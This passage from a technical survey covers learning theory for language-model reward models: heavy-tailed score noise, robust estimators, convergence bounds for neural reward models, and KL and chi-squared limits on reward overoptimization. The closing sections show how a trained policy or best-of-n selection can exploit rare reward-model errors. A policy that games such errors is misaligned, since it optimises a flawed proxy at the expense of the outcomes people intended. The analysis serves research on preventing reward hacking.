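A simple class shows where the slow rate comes from. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, and the class contains functions that equal 1 on some interval and 0 elsewhere. If the noise has a tail like t^(−2), the largest of 100,000 noise values is around 316. Predicting 1 instead of 0 at that point lowers its squared loss by 631 and raises the loss at every other point in the interval by 1 on average. The interval therefore has a lower total loss than the correct answer as long as it contains fewer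 than about 630 other points. If the shortest interval in the class contains 316 points, the squared error is at least 0.0032, which is n^(−1/2) for n = 100,000. (Without a minimum length, the fit could isolate the outlier in a tiny interval and add little error, so Han and Wellner's hard examples exclude very short intervals.) In a reward model, the equivalent would be one extreme score that raises the predictions for many similar responses.

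Han and Wellner prove that some classes do converge this slowly, up to logarithmic factors, in a theorem where p grows slowly with n. Other classes, such as increasing functions on an interval, do better than the general bound. Increasing functions have α = 1, yet two moments are enough for the Gaussian rate.

The slow rate is a flaw of least squares. Minimising the average absolute error on the same data gives the faster rate n^(−1/(2+α)) if the noise has median zero, a finite mean, a smooth enough density and a scale that is not too small.

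### Noise that depends on the input

Independence between noise and inputs is a strong assumption for reward data, because long or difficult responses probably get more variable scores than short factual ones.

Han and Wellner show how badly least squares can do without it. Take a single feature X and let Y = cX + ξ, where ξ = ±X with a random sign. The noise has mean zero for every X. The least-squares estimate of c has error

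Σ ±Xᵢ² / Σ Xᵢ².

If X has a tail like t^(−2.2), its variance is finite, but X² has finite moments only below order 1.1. The numerator then grows like n^0.91 and the denominator like n, so the error shrinks only like n^(−0.09). For n = 100,000 that is 0.35, compared with about 0.003 for independent noise of finite variance. The error shrinks this slowly because the noise is largest where the feature has the most influence on the fit. Tails closer to t^(−2) make the rate even slower. In a modified example, the noise has any chosen number of finite moments and the error shrinks just as slowly, so no moment condition on the noise alone can guarantee a rate.

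Kuchibhotla and Patra (2019), in *On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors*, replace independence with the assumption that the conditional variance E[ξ² | z] is at most σ² for every input z. This excludes the example above, where the conditional variance is X². They also assume q ≥ 2 finite moments and a uniformly bounded class.

Their result depends on how one measures entropy. If the covers control the largest difference between two functions, they recover Han and Wellner's rate and the same threshold of 1 + 2/α moments. With the weaker bracketing entropy, which controls average differences, their general bound is n^(−1/(α + 2q/(q−1))). For α = 1, this is n^(−1/4) with three moments and n^(−1/5) with two. They leave open whether least squares can be that slow or whether the proof is loose.

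Smoothness helps, because a smooth function cannot jump up to meet one outlier and come straight back down. If the slope of Δ is limited and Δ reaches a height h, it must stay above h/2 over a width proportional to h. Its mean square is then at least of order h³, so an L2 distance of δ allows a height of order δ^(2/3) at most. Using this, Kuchibhotla and Patra lower the requirement for functions with limited slope on an interval from 3 moments to 7/3. With exactly two moments, their bound is n^(−0.3), between the n^(−1/4) of the general theory and the Gaussian n^(−1/3). For functions of d variables with smoothness γ > d/2, the requirement is

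q ≥ 2 + (2dγ − d²)/(2γ² + d²),

which is never more than 2.37, whatever γ and d are.

These results also hold for a convex class that does not contain f*, if we replace f* with the best function in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex class.

Even when least squares converges at the same rate as under Gaussian noise, heavy tails weaken its high-confidence guarantees. Kuchibhotla and Patra bound the probability that the error exceeds t times its rate by a constant times t^(−q), and note that least squares cannot do better in general. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the error bound by 3.7 for q = 3, compared with about 1.5 for a Gaussian tail.

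### Chaining with sub-Weibull tails

Noise with a sub-Weibull tail of order θ below 1 has no exponential moment, but all its ordinary moments are finite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend chaining to this case. For N variables with scale 1 and θ = 1/2, they bound the expected maximum by

(ln(N + e))².

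For a million variables this is 191, whereas √(ln N) is 3.7. The bound holds even if the variables are dependent, and the maximum of independent Weibull variables does grow this fast. The usual proof applies exp(x^θ) − 1 to the maximum and then uses Jensen's inequality. When θ is below 1, that function is not convex near zero, so the bound includes a constant, e in this example, to cover small values.

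Using this inequality at every radius of the chain gives

E[sup X_f] ≤ 4 · C · K_θ · ∫ H(s)^(1/θ) ds,

where H is the entropy, C is the scale per unit of distance and K_θ depends only on θ. For θ = 1/2, K_θ is about 5. At an entropy of 100, the integrand is 10 for θ = 2, 100 for θ = 1 and 10,000 for θ = 1/2. If the entropy is 1/s, as for functions with limited slope, the integrand for θ = 1/2 is 1/s² and the integral is infinite.

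This is far too pessimistic for a reward model. Sub-Weibull noise has more than three moments, so if the noise is independent of the inputs, Han and Wellner's theorem gives the full Gaussian rate for the same class. The chaining bound of Zhang and colleagues applies to any process with the right tails, including a single draw, so it cannot account for the averaging in an empirical risk.

An average of n independent terms can be far from its mean in two ways. Many terms can each be slightly too large, or one term can be enormous. Many small contributions are the likelier cause of a moderate deviation, and they produce a Gaussian tail. A single enormous term is the likelier cause of an extreme deviation, but it enters the average divided by n. Kuchibhotla and Chakrabortty make this precise. For independent terms of mean zero, scale K and order θ below 1, the average exceeds

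c · K · (√(t/n) + t^(1/θ)/n)

in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−t), where c depends only on θ. A union bound over exp(H) functions replaces t with roughly H. With H = 100, θ = 1/2 and a million scores, the bracket is 0.02. Applying the maximal inequality directly to the averages would give H^(1/θ)/√n, which is 10. The entropy is still raised to the power 1/θ, but only in the term divided by n.

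These figures leave out large constants. For θ = 1/2, the explicit factors are about 36,000 on the Gaussian term and 400,000 on the other, so a single constant c that covers both terms has to be about 400,000. Another of their inequalities multiplies the Gaussian term by only 7, but it multiplies the other term by (ln 2n)^(1/θ) and an unspecified constant.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that any uniform bound is looser because it must cover functions the algorithm would never choose. They replace entropy with a measure of how much the fitted function depends on the sample. The usual measure, based on KL divergence, can stay small while rare extreme events dominate the error, so they use one based on Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to such events.

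### The small-ball method

Linear regression with well-behaved features reaches its usual rate with little more than a finite noise variance, even though Han and Wellner's threshold of 1 + 2/α seems to be highest for linear reward models. The entropy of these models grows only logarithmically, so α can be arbitrarily close to 0 and the threshold arbitrarily large.

Shahar Mendelson's *small-ball method* explains why. In the inequality that starts Han and Wellner's argument, the average of Δ² on the left needs only a lower bound. Suppose there are constants u and β such that

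P(|Δ| ≥ u · √E[Δ²]) ≥ β

for every difference Δ between two functions in the class. In a large enough sample, at least a share β/2 of the values of Δ² is then above u²E[Δ²], so their average is at least (β/2)u²E[Δ²]. Unusually large values only raise the average, so this step works even if Δ has heavy tails. For normal features and linear functions, u = 1/2 gives β = 0.62.

The correlation with the noise on the right-hand side still needs an upper bound. Han and Wellner credit Mendelson and coauthors with showing that 2 + ε moments of noise suffice in classes with sub-Gaussian differences, even if the noise depends on the input. The example with ξ = ±X is consistent with this result because its single feature is far from sub-Gaussian.

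Many function classes violate the small-ball condition. A function that equals 1 on an interval of probability w and 0 elsewhere is nonzero with probability w, so β must shrink to zero as w does. Kuchibhotla and Patra list classes of smooth, monotone and convex functions as further examples. Rare binary features also make β small. If exactly 1% of responses are refusals and two reward models differ only in the weight on the centred refusal feature, β is at most 0.01 for any u above about 0.1. The sample must then be large enough to contain many refusals.

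### Estimating the risk robustly

Another approach is to replace the average loss that ERM minimizes with a better estimate of the risk. If the loss of one function has variance v, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that its sample mean is within √(v/(nκ)) of the risk with probability at least 1 − κ. A union bound over a million functions at 95% confidence requires κ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each function, and Chebyshev's bound grows rapidly as κ falls. The table compares three estimates in units of √(v/n).

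| Estimate of the risk | One function | A million functions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, by Chebyshev | 4.5 | 4,472 |
| Median of block means | 9.8 | 23 |
| Catoni's estimator | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With v = 1 and 100,000 scores, the last column corresponds to errors of 14, 0.07 and 0.02. Both robust estimates assume only a finite variance, and with either one the dependence on the number of events in a union bound is again logarithmic.

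### Catoni's estimator

In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015) build a learning method on an estimator by Olivier Catoni. Let φ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and φ(x) = −φ(−x) for x < 0. The method has three steps.

1. For a candidate reward function f, compute the loss ℓᵢ on each scored response.
2. Find the number m that solves Σ φ(h(ℓᵢ − m)) = 0, where h is a small scale parameter. This m is the estimated risk of f.
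3. Choose the function with the smallest m.

Near zero, φ(x) is close to x, so ordinary losses count almost fully, but the influence of a huge loss grows only logarithmically with its size. With n = 100,000, v = 1 and h = √(2/(nv)), a single loss that is a million too large moves the sample mean by 10 and Catoni's estimate by about 0.04. This damping biases the estimate by at most hv, which is about 0.0045 here.

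The method assumes independent draws and a known upper bound v on the variance of every function's loss. For the squared loss, that means four finite moments of noise; for the absolute loss, two are enough. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, and for large enough n, the excess risk is at most

12 · √(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + L · ln(2/δ) · (γ₂/√n + γ₁/n),

where L is a universal constant. The functionals γ₂ and γ₁ are those of generic chaining, with distances between losses measured by root mean square for γ₂ and by the largest difference for γ₁. At 95% confidence, with v = 1 and 100,000 scores, the first term alone is 0.11. The bound has the slow rate in n.

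For the squared loss with unbounded scores, γ₁ is infinite because the difference between two squared losses grows with Y. Brownlees and colleagues prove a second theorem for such cases, which measures γ₂ on the sample instead. The method takes a moderate amount of computation. Each evaluation requires solving an equation for m, and the gradient of m is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses. However, the objective may not be convex even if the loss is.

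### Median-of-means

*Median-of-means* estimates a risk by splitting the sample into k blocks, averaging the loss in each and taking the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2√(vk/n) of the risk with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than this only if at least half the block averages are, which has probability at most exp(−k/8).

As Brownlees and colleagues note, this method needs no bound on v, and it still works when the variance is infinite, though at a slower rate, provided the moment of order 1 + ε is finite. However, k depends on the confidence level, and the constants are larger than for Catoni's estimator.

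Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson turned the idea into a learning method for the squared loss, the *median-of-means tournament*. A function f wins a match against g if its average loss is lower than g's in more than half the blocks. The procedure selects a function that wins all its matches against functions not close to it. Over a convex class with mild moment conditions, this achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and confidence, which ERM does not achieve under heavy tails. But it requires comparing every pair of functions, so nobody could run it directly on a neural reward model.

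Geoffrey Chinot, Guillaume Lecué and Matthieu Lerasle studied a more practical version for convex Lipschitz losses. It chooses the f that minimises

max over g of median over blocks of (average loss of f − average loss of g).

Because a Lipschitz loss cannot change faster than the prediction, the guarantee needs hardly any moment conditions on the noise in Y. It requires only a few finite moments of the inputs, whereas the corresponding result for ERM assumes sub-Gaussian inputs. It also still holds when some data points are corrupted. However, it requires a Bernstein condition near the best function. Computing the maximum over g would mean training a second reward model against the first. The logistic loss is Lipschitz, so this method could also help with binary comparisons whose features are heavy-tailed.

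### Huber loss and clipping

The *Huber loss* of a residual e = Y − f(z) is e²/2 if |e| ≤ τ and τ|e| − τ²/2 otherwise. In gradient descent, this caps the magnitude of each residual at τ. The loss is convex in the prediction and takes almost no extra computation.

*Adaptive Huber regression* raises the threshold τ with the sample size, so the bias disappears as data accumulate. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) describes versions for linear rewards that only require the noise to have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, though τ must be matched to the noise scale. The paper also replaces the usual algorithm, which solves a new optimisation problem over past data in every round, with a single-pass update.

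The Huber loss is biased when the noise is skewed. If the noise ξ has variance σ², the average amount by which |ξ| exceeds τ is at most σ²/(4τ), so τ = 10σ limits the bias to about 0.025σ. A small τ moves the target from the mean towards the median. If the noise has the same distribution for every response, this shifts all rewards by the same constant and has no effect on policy training. If the skew varies between responses, their ranking can change. For example, if reading times are log-normal, with a median of 60 seconds and a log-scale standard deviation of 1.5 for one response, and 80 seconds and 0.5 for another, the first has the higher mean (185 seconds against 91) but the lower median.

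*Clipping* replaces each score Y with the nearest value between −τ and τ before fitting. The clipped scores are bounded, so the chaining theorem applies to them, but the model learns the mean of the clipped score instead of the mean of Y. If E[Y² | z] is at most s² for every input, this bias is at most s²/τ. The fast-rate term is of order τ²H/n. Balancing it against the squared bias gives τ of about s(n/H)^(1/4) and an error of order s²√(H/n), which is the slow rate again. For the earlier linear example with H = 1,261 and n = 100,000, τ is about 3s and the error is about 0.11s² before constants. Unlike the Huber loss, clipping also cuts off scores that are high because the response is excellent, and its effect depends on where zero lies on the scale.

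### Tests on reward models

No published work seems to test Catoni-type, median-of-means or adaptive Huber fitting on a language-model reward model with heavy-tailed scores. Brownlees and colleagues tested their method in simulations of regression and clustering, where it clearly improved on ERM. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, but their remedy, Rényi regularisation, changes how the policy is trained on a reward.

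Robust methods for reward learning mostly target wrong preference labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* sorts these methods into three types: modelling the noise and fitting it jointly with the reward, using training losses to pick out clean examples, and changing the loss, for example by label smoothing. A method's success with flipped labels is weak evidence that it will work with unbounded scores, where a single extreme value can dominate the squared loss.

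## What has been proved for neural reward models, and are the numbers informative?

Several papers prove that a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons converges to the true reward, first for linear rewards and later for general function classes and deep networks. At realistic model sizes, the bounds are mostly uninformative. For a network with billions of trained parameters, the bound on the excess risk is thousands of times larger than the loss from guessing. Much tighter bounds exist for models that compress well, but they cover training on rewards that a program checks, not reward models.

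### Linear rewards and general classes

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study linear rewards with fixed features. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that features and weights have bounded length, so every reward difference lies between −b and b for some b. With probability at least 1 − exp(−t), the root mean square error of the fitted reward differences is then at most a constant times

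(1/σ′(b)) · √((d + t)/n).

The proof does not need a covering argument. At the true weights, the gradient of the average loss is an average of independent, bounded terms with mean zero, so its size is of order √(d/n). The loss has curvature of at least σ′(b), so a gradient this small limits how far the minimum can be from the true weights. The lemma as printed uses half the range, but its proof needs the full range. This is a fixed-design result, so it applies only to the labelled pairs.

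A good fit on those pairs can still produce a bad policy. In the paper's example, four responses have rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare the first two n − 1 times, and the second and third once. That single label is wrong with probability 27%, and when it is, the fitted model usually gives one of the two worst responses the highest score. Picking the top-scoring response loses more than 0.1 in reward on average, however large n is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that a *pessimistic* policy, which maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data, avoids this failure.

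Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the pessimistic approach to general function classes in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the class contains the true reward and that all rewards lie between 0 and b. They first bound the mean squared error in preference probabilities by a constant times H/n, where H is an entropy. As in the Hellinger argument for correct models, this step does not depend on the range of the rewards. But converting probabilities into reward differences multiplies the squared error by 1/σ′(b)², or about 22,600 for b = 5. Starting from the Hellinger distance instead would reduce this factor to π²/σ′(b), about 1,500. More recent guarantees still contain a constant of this kind, including the one in *OPRIDE* (2026) for a method that chooses which pairs from an existing dataset to label.

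The analysis by Zhan and colleagues does not require recovering the model's weights, which helps with neural networks. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao extend their bound to rewards that are non-linear in the weights, but the extended bound has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem. Both papers assume that training finds the best fit in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

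### Deep networks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the assumption that the class contains the true reward. They consider a finite set of possible responses and describe each prompt by d numbers between 0 and 1. For each response, they assume the true reward is a smooth function of the prompt, where the smoothness β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives.

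Their proof splits the excess risk relative to the true reward difference f*:

R(f_n) − R(f*) ≤ 2 · sup |R(f) − R_n(f)| + min [R(f) − R(f*)],

where the supremum and minimum run over all networks of a given width and depth. The first term is the *stochastic error*, which comes from having a finite sample. The second is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the network. A larger network has a smaller approximation error but a larger stochastic error.

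Luo and colleagues bound the stochastic error with a single cover of radius 1/n, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, without chaining. The result grows with the square root of the number of parameters times the depth. For the approximation error, they use a known theorem about how well networks of a given size can represent smooth functions. Letting the depth grow roughly like √n balances the two errors and gives a rate of

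n^(−β/(d+2β)),

up to logarithmic factors. Three constants depend on the range of the reward differences:

- κ0 is the largest possible loss, and it multiplies the stochastic error.
- κ1 is the steepest slope of the loss, and it turns an error in the reward into an error in the loss.
- κ2 is the smallest curvature of the loss. Dividing the excess risk by κ2 gives a bound on the squared reward error.

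For the Bradley–Terry model, their values are as follows.

| Largest reward difference | κ0 | κ1 | κ2 | κ0/κ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 20 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.0066 | 750 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.000045 | 220,000 |

The bound on the squared reward error is proportional to κ0/κ2, and its rate, n^(−β/(d+2β)), is slower than it needs to be. In ordinary regression, the best possible rate for the squared error of a β-smooth function has twice the exponent, n^(−2β/(d+2β)). The proof loses half the exponent because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the small variance of functions close to the truth. With d = 10, β = 1 and n = 100,000 comparisons, the bound's rate is 0.38 and the regression rate is 0.15.

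The finite set of responses is a more serious restriction. Luo and colleagues require annotators to compare responses often enough that the comparison graph is well connected. Their error bound is inversely proportional to an eigenvalue of the graph that measures this connectivity. For k responses, the eigenvalue is at most 2/(k − 1), so the bound grows at least in proportion to k. This suits a recommender system with few options, but a language model can write an astronomical number of responses, most of which never appear in the data.

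| | Linear rewards | General class | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | In the class | In the class | Smooth, possibly outside the class |
| Preference model | Bradley–Terry | Any known increasing link | Known log-concave link; ties allowed |
| Range | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |
| Responses | Any | Any | Finite set, well connected by comparisons |
| Error covers | Labelled pairs | New pairs from the same distribution | New prompts from the same distribution |
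| Squared reward error | d/n | H/n | n^(−β/(d+2β)) |

### Clear preferences and regret

Reward errors matter to a policy that picks the highest-scoring response only if they change its choice. Its *regret* is the true reward it loses on average by not always picking the best response. Luo and colleagues show that regret is smaller when people have clear preferences. Their *margin condition* considers the probability that an annotator prefers the best response to a given alternative. The share of prompts on which this probability is at most 1/2 + t must not exceed a constant times

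t^(α/(1−α)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Values of α near 1 mean that close calls are very rare.

If the mean squared reward error is e², the regret is provably at most of order (e²)^(1/(3−2α)). The proof uses a threshold η. When the best response to a prompt leads by less than η, a wrong choice adds little regret, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. On other prompts, the policy chooses wrongly only if the reward error exceeds η, which is unlikely by Markov's inequality.

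For those large errors, the proof assumes the worst possible regret. But the regret on a prompt cannot exceed the sum of the reward errors there, and using this fact improves the exponent to 1/(2−α). The table compares the two bounds for e² = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| α | Exponent in the paper | Regret | Improved exponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 1/3 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
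| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.046 |
| Near 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The margin condition therefore helps with either argument, but by less than the paper's own comparison suggests.

Clear preferences also make the reward harder to fit, because Chardon and colleagues showed that the fit needs enough close calls, meaning comparisons where the two responses are almost equally preferred. Luo and colleagues require few close calls between the best response and its rivals, because a policy can then perform well despite larger errors in the learned reward. A dataset could satisfy both conditions if its close calls are mostly between mediocre responses.

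Luo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data with ten-dimensional prompts, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons. They trained networks of 64 to about 20 million parameters, 50 times each. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, as the split into two errors predicts, but a wide range of sizes came close to the minimum. In a second experiment, they replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose with the share replaced. The experiment shows that ambiguous labels do harm, but it does not isolate the margin condition, because the labels became less informative while the true rewards stayed the same.

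### Replacing the bounded range

Most of the stochastic-error argument still holds if reward differences are unbounded but sub-Gaussian, with a norm of at most K for the true reward function and every function in the class. The logistic loss is at most ln 2 plus the absolute value of the reward difference, so its fluctuations are also sub-Gaussian, and a multiple of K can replace κ0. The slope κ1 never exceeds 1. The cover must use a distance that stays finite for unbounded functions, such as the distance between weight vectors in the chaining theorem of Balázs and colleagues.

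The conversion into rewards fails when the range is infinite, because κ2 is then zero. One remedy is to convert only the pairs with moderate differences. A sub-Gaussian difference exceeds K√(ln(2n)) on at most a fraction 1/n of pairs. With K = 2 and n = 100,000, this cutoff is 7.0, and 1/σ′ there is about 1,100. The value of 1/σ′ at the cutoff grows more slowly than any power of n, so the exponent of the rate does not change.

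With subexponential differences, the cutoff is K · ln(2n), and 1/σ′ grows like (2n)^K. For K = 1, this growth completely cancels a 1/n rate. Whether the tails are sub-Gaussian or subexponential therefore matters much more for recovering rewards than for excess risk, where both give the slow rate.

### Putting in realistic numbers

The linear bound is the easiest to evaluate. Consider a reward model that uses the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and trains only the final weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao leave their constant unspecified, but following their proof with explicit constants gives, at 95% confidence, a root mean square error of at most

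(1/(2σ′(b))) · √((d + 2√(3d) + 6)/n).

A model that predicts a difference of 0 for every pair has an error of at most b, so a bound above b is useless.

| Largest difference b | Bound with 100,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a bound below b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 16 | 980,000 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 5.2 billion |

The guarantee is informative if annotators are never more than 88% certain, but useless if they are 99.3% certain of some choices. Bounding the error in preference probabilities avoids the factor 1/σ′(b), but the bound still depends on the dimension. With 4,096 features instead of 100, the bound on the root mean square error in probability in the earlier Hellinger example is 1.02, whereas a model that always predicts 50% is never off by more than 0.5.

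Training the whole network makes matters far worse. Take 7 billion parameters, differences of up to 5 and 100,000 comparisons, and suppose generously that each parameter adds only 1 to the entropy. The stochastic part of the bound of Luo and colleagues is then

2√2 · κ0 · √(7,000,000,000/100,000) ≈ 3,700.

Getting below 0.693, the loss from guessing, would take about 2.9 trillion comparisons. The actual bound is larger because it also multiplies the number of parameters by the depth and a logarithm.

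The smoothness rate is no better. If d is 4,096 and β is 1, then n^(−β/(d+2β)) is 0.997 for 100,000 comparisons, and halving it would require 2^4098 times as many comparisons. Real prompts probably vary along far fewer dimensions than their feature vectors have, and a rate based on that smaller number would be better, but Luo and colleagues' theorem uses the full dimension.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

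A bound based on a cover has the same complexity term for every function in a class, although training may end at an unusually simple one. *PAC-Bayes* bounds use this simplicity. They start with a prior distribution over functions, fixed before anyone sees the data, and are larger when the fitted function was less likely under that prior.

The compression version gives a function that takes C bits to describe a prior probability of roughly 2^(−C). The union bound can divide the failure probability in the same proportions, so that simple functions get larger shares. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the gap between the sample average and the true value is then at most about

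√((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/κ))/(2n)),

where κ is the failure probability. The number of parameters matters only through C. For a fine-tuned model, C counts the bits needed to describe the changes to the pretrained weights. But 7 billion changes stored at 16 bits each would still give a bound of over 600, so the changes must compress extremely well.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a teacher model on tasks that a program can check, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting only a tiny set of numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

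Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The datasets ranged from about 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks. In the three domains with the smallest datasets, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7 to 8 points, which implies an update of roughly 7,000 bits, or less than a kilobyte. Fine-tuning the same model with a standard low-rank method gave useless bounds.

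These results concern policies rather than reward models, but the same inequality applies to a reward model's accuracy on comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons and an update of 7,000 bits, the bound subtracts about 16 percentage points from training accuracy. A training accuracy of 75% would therefore guarantee about 59% on new comparisons, which is better than chance. Experiments would have to show whether such a small update can reach 75%. Accuracy is also easier to bound than the logistic loss, which is unbounded when rewards are unbounded.

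A test set gives a tighter bound for an existing reward model, with no compression penalty, provided the model was chosen without looking at the test data. With 10,000 held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below its measured accuracy, whatever the model's size. However, a test set measures only the risk, not the excess risk.

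### How held-out loss falls in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models improve with more data, using a large reward model in place of human annotators and fitting smaller ones to its labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the fitted models barely beat chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data helped, and larger models generally improved faster. Bounds that count parameters predict the opposite, since they require more comparisons for a larger model.

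*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended such measurements to 15 million comparisons from public forums and models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The ability to spot deceptively flawed answers improved steadily with data and model size. Gains on questions with objectively correct answers appeared in the larger models, while tests of subjective preference showed no scaling trend.

A flat curve on the subjective tests could mean that the models had reached the limit set by disagreement between annotators, where the excess risk is small. It could also mean that forum users and the test annotators want different things, in which case more forum data would not help. Held-out loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Collecting several labels for each test pair would help, because the lowest achievable loss can be estimated from how much they disagree.

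## Does a small excess risk protect a policy trained against the reward model?

A small excess risk does not by itself protect the policy. Excess risk averages over the responses that annotators compared, while training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. An error too rare to affect the average can therefore dominate the trained policy's output. Protecting the policy also requires limiting how far training moves it, and which kind of limit works depends on how heavy the tail of the reward model's error is.

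Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response, which it overrates by 100. The reference policy produces that response once in a million samples. The mean squared error is 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01, so the root mean square error is 0.1. If all responses are in fact equally good, the excess risk is only about 0.0001. Classical theory predicts an excess risk five times as large for a well-fitted linear model with 100 features trained on 100,000 comparisons. A dataset of that size has only an 18% chance of containing the overrated response.

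Now take a policy that produces this output 5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its mean error is 5, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is

0.05 · ln(0.05/10⁻⁶) + 0.95 · ln(0.95) ≈ 0.49 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence for natural logarithms. That is a small move, about the same as choosing the best of three responses. If the error had been normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, no policy at this distance could have had a mean error above 0.1.

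A KL penalty can lead to this policy. If all other responses score 0, the policy that maximises the penalised reward produces the bad output 5% of the time when the penalty coefficient τ is 9.2, and 99.8% of the time when τ is 5.

### What a KL limit guarantees

Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward, shifted for each prompt so that its mean under the reference policy is zero. Such a shift does not affect training. Write E_π and E_ref for averages over the trained and reference policies. Jensen's inequality gives, for any function h,

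E_π[h] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(h)].

Suppose e is sub-Gaussian in the sense that E_ref[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. For a normal variable, σ is the standard deviation. Setting h = λe and dividing by λ gives E_π[e] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2. The best choice is λ = √(2KL)/σ, which gives

E_π[e] ≤ √(2σ² · KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for the reward itself, which limits how much any training algorithm can raise the reward. It also gives a version for sub-gamma variables, whose tails may be as heavy as exponential. This version adds a term c · KL, where c is the scale of the exponential part. If the error has light tails of either kind, a policy close to the reference policy has a small mean error.

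The error in the example is bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 19, not 0.1, and the resulting bound is also about 19. A test set can provide an estimate of the root mean square error but little information about σ, which depends on outputs that almost never appear.

### What the mean squared error guarantees

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that does not involve σ. Let w = π/π_ref be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. Then

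E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²] = √(1 + χ²) · ε,

where ε is the root mean square error and χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] is the *chi-squared divergence*. In the example, w is 50,000 on the bad output, 1 + χ² is about 2,501 and the bound is 5.0, which matches the actual error. The KL divergence is only 0.49 because it averages the logarithm of w, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages its square.

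*Rényi divergences* extend this idea. For an order α above 1, the divergence is D_α = ln E_ref[w^α]/(α − 1). It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and it equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives the third row of the table. In that row, p = α/(α − 1), and ‖e‖_p is the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the absolute error.

| Limit on the policy | Requirement on the error | Bound on the mean error | Value in the example |
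|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Sub-Gaussian with scale σ | √(2σ² · KL) | 19 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Finite mean square | ε · √(1 + χ²) | 5.0 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | Finite moment of order p | exp((α − 1)D_α/α) · ‖e‖_p | 5.0 |
| Largest value of w | Finite mean absolute error | Largest w times the mean absolute error | 5.0 |

A stricter limit on the policy thus allows heavier tails in the error.

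### Best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n* sampling requires no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Mroueh proves that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, under a mild assumption about how responses relate to scores.

The chi-squared divergence follows from the rank of the chosen response. If u is the share of reference responses that score lower, then u has density n · u^(n−1). Integrating the square of this density from 0 to 1 gives 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1). The mean error is therefore at most

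ε · n/√(2n − 1),

which is close to ε√(n/2) for large n. The table uses ε = 0.1, and the sub-Gaussian column assumes σ = 0.1. The last column gives the actual mean error for the one-in-a-million output.

| n | KL divergence | Sub-Gaussian bound | Bound from the mean square | Mean error from the rare output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
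| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.41 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

The error can actually grow like √n. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a thousand by 3.16, which again makes ε equal to 0.1. Best-of-1,000 then picks an overrated response 63% of the time, so the mean error is 2.0.

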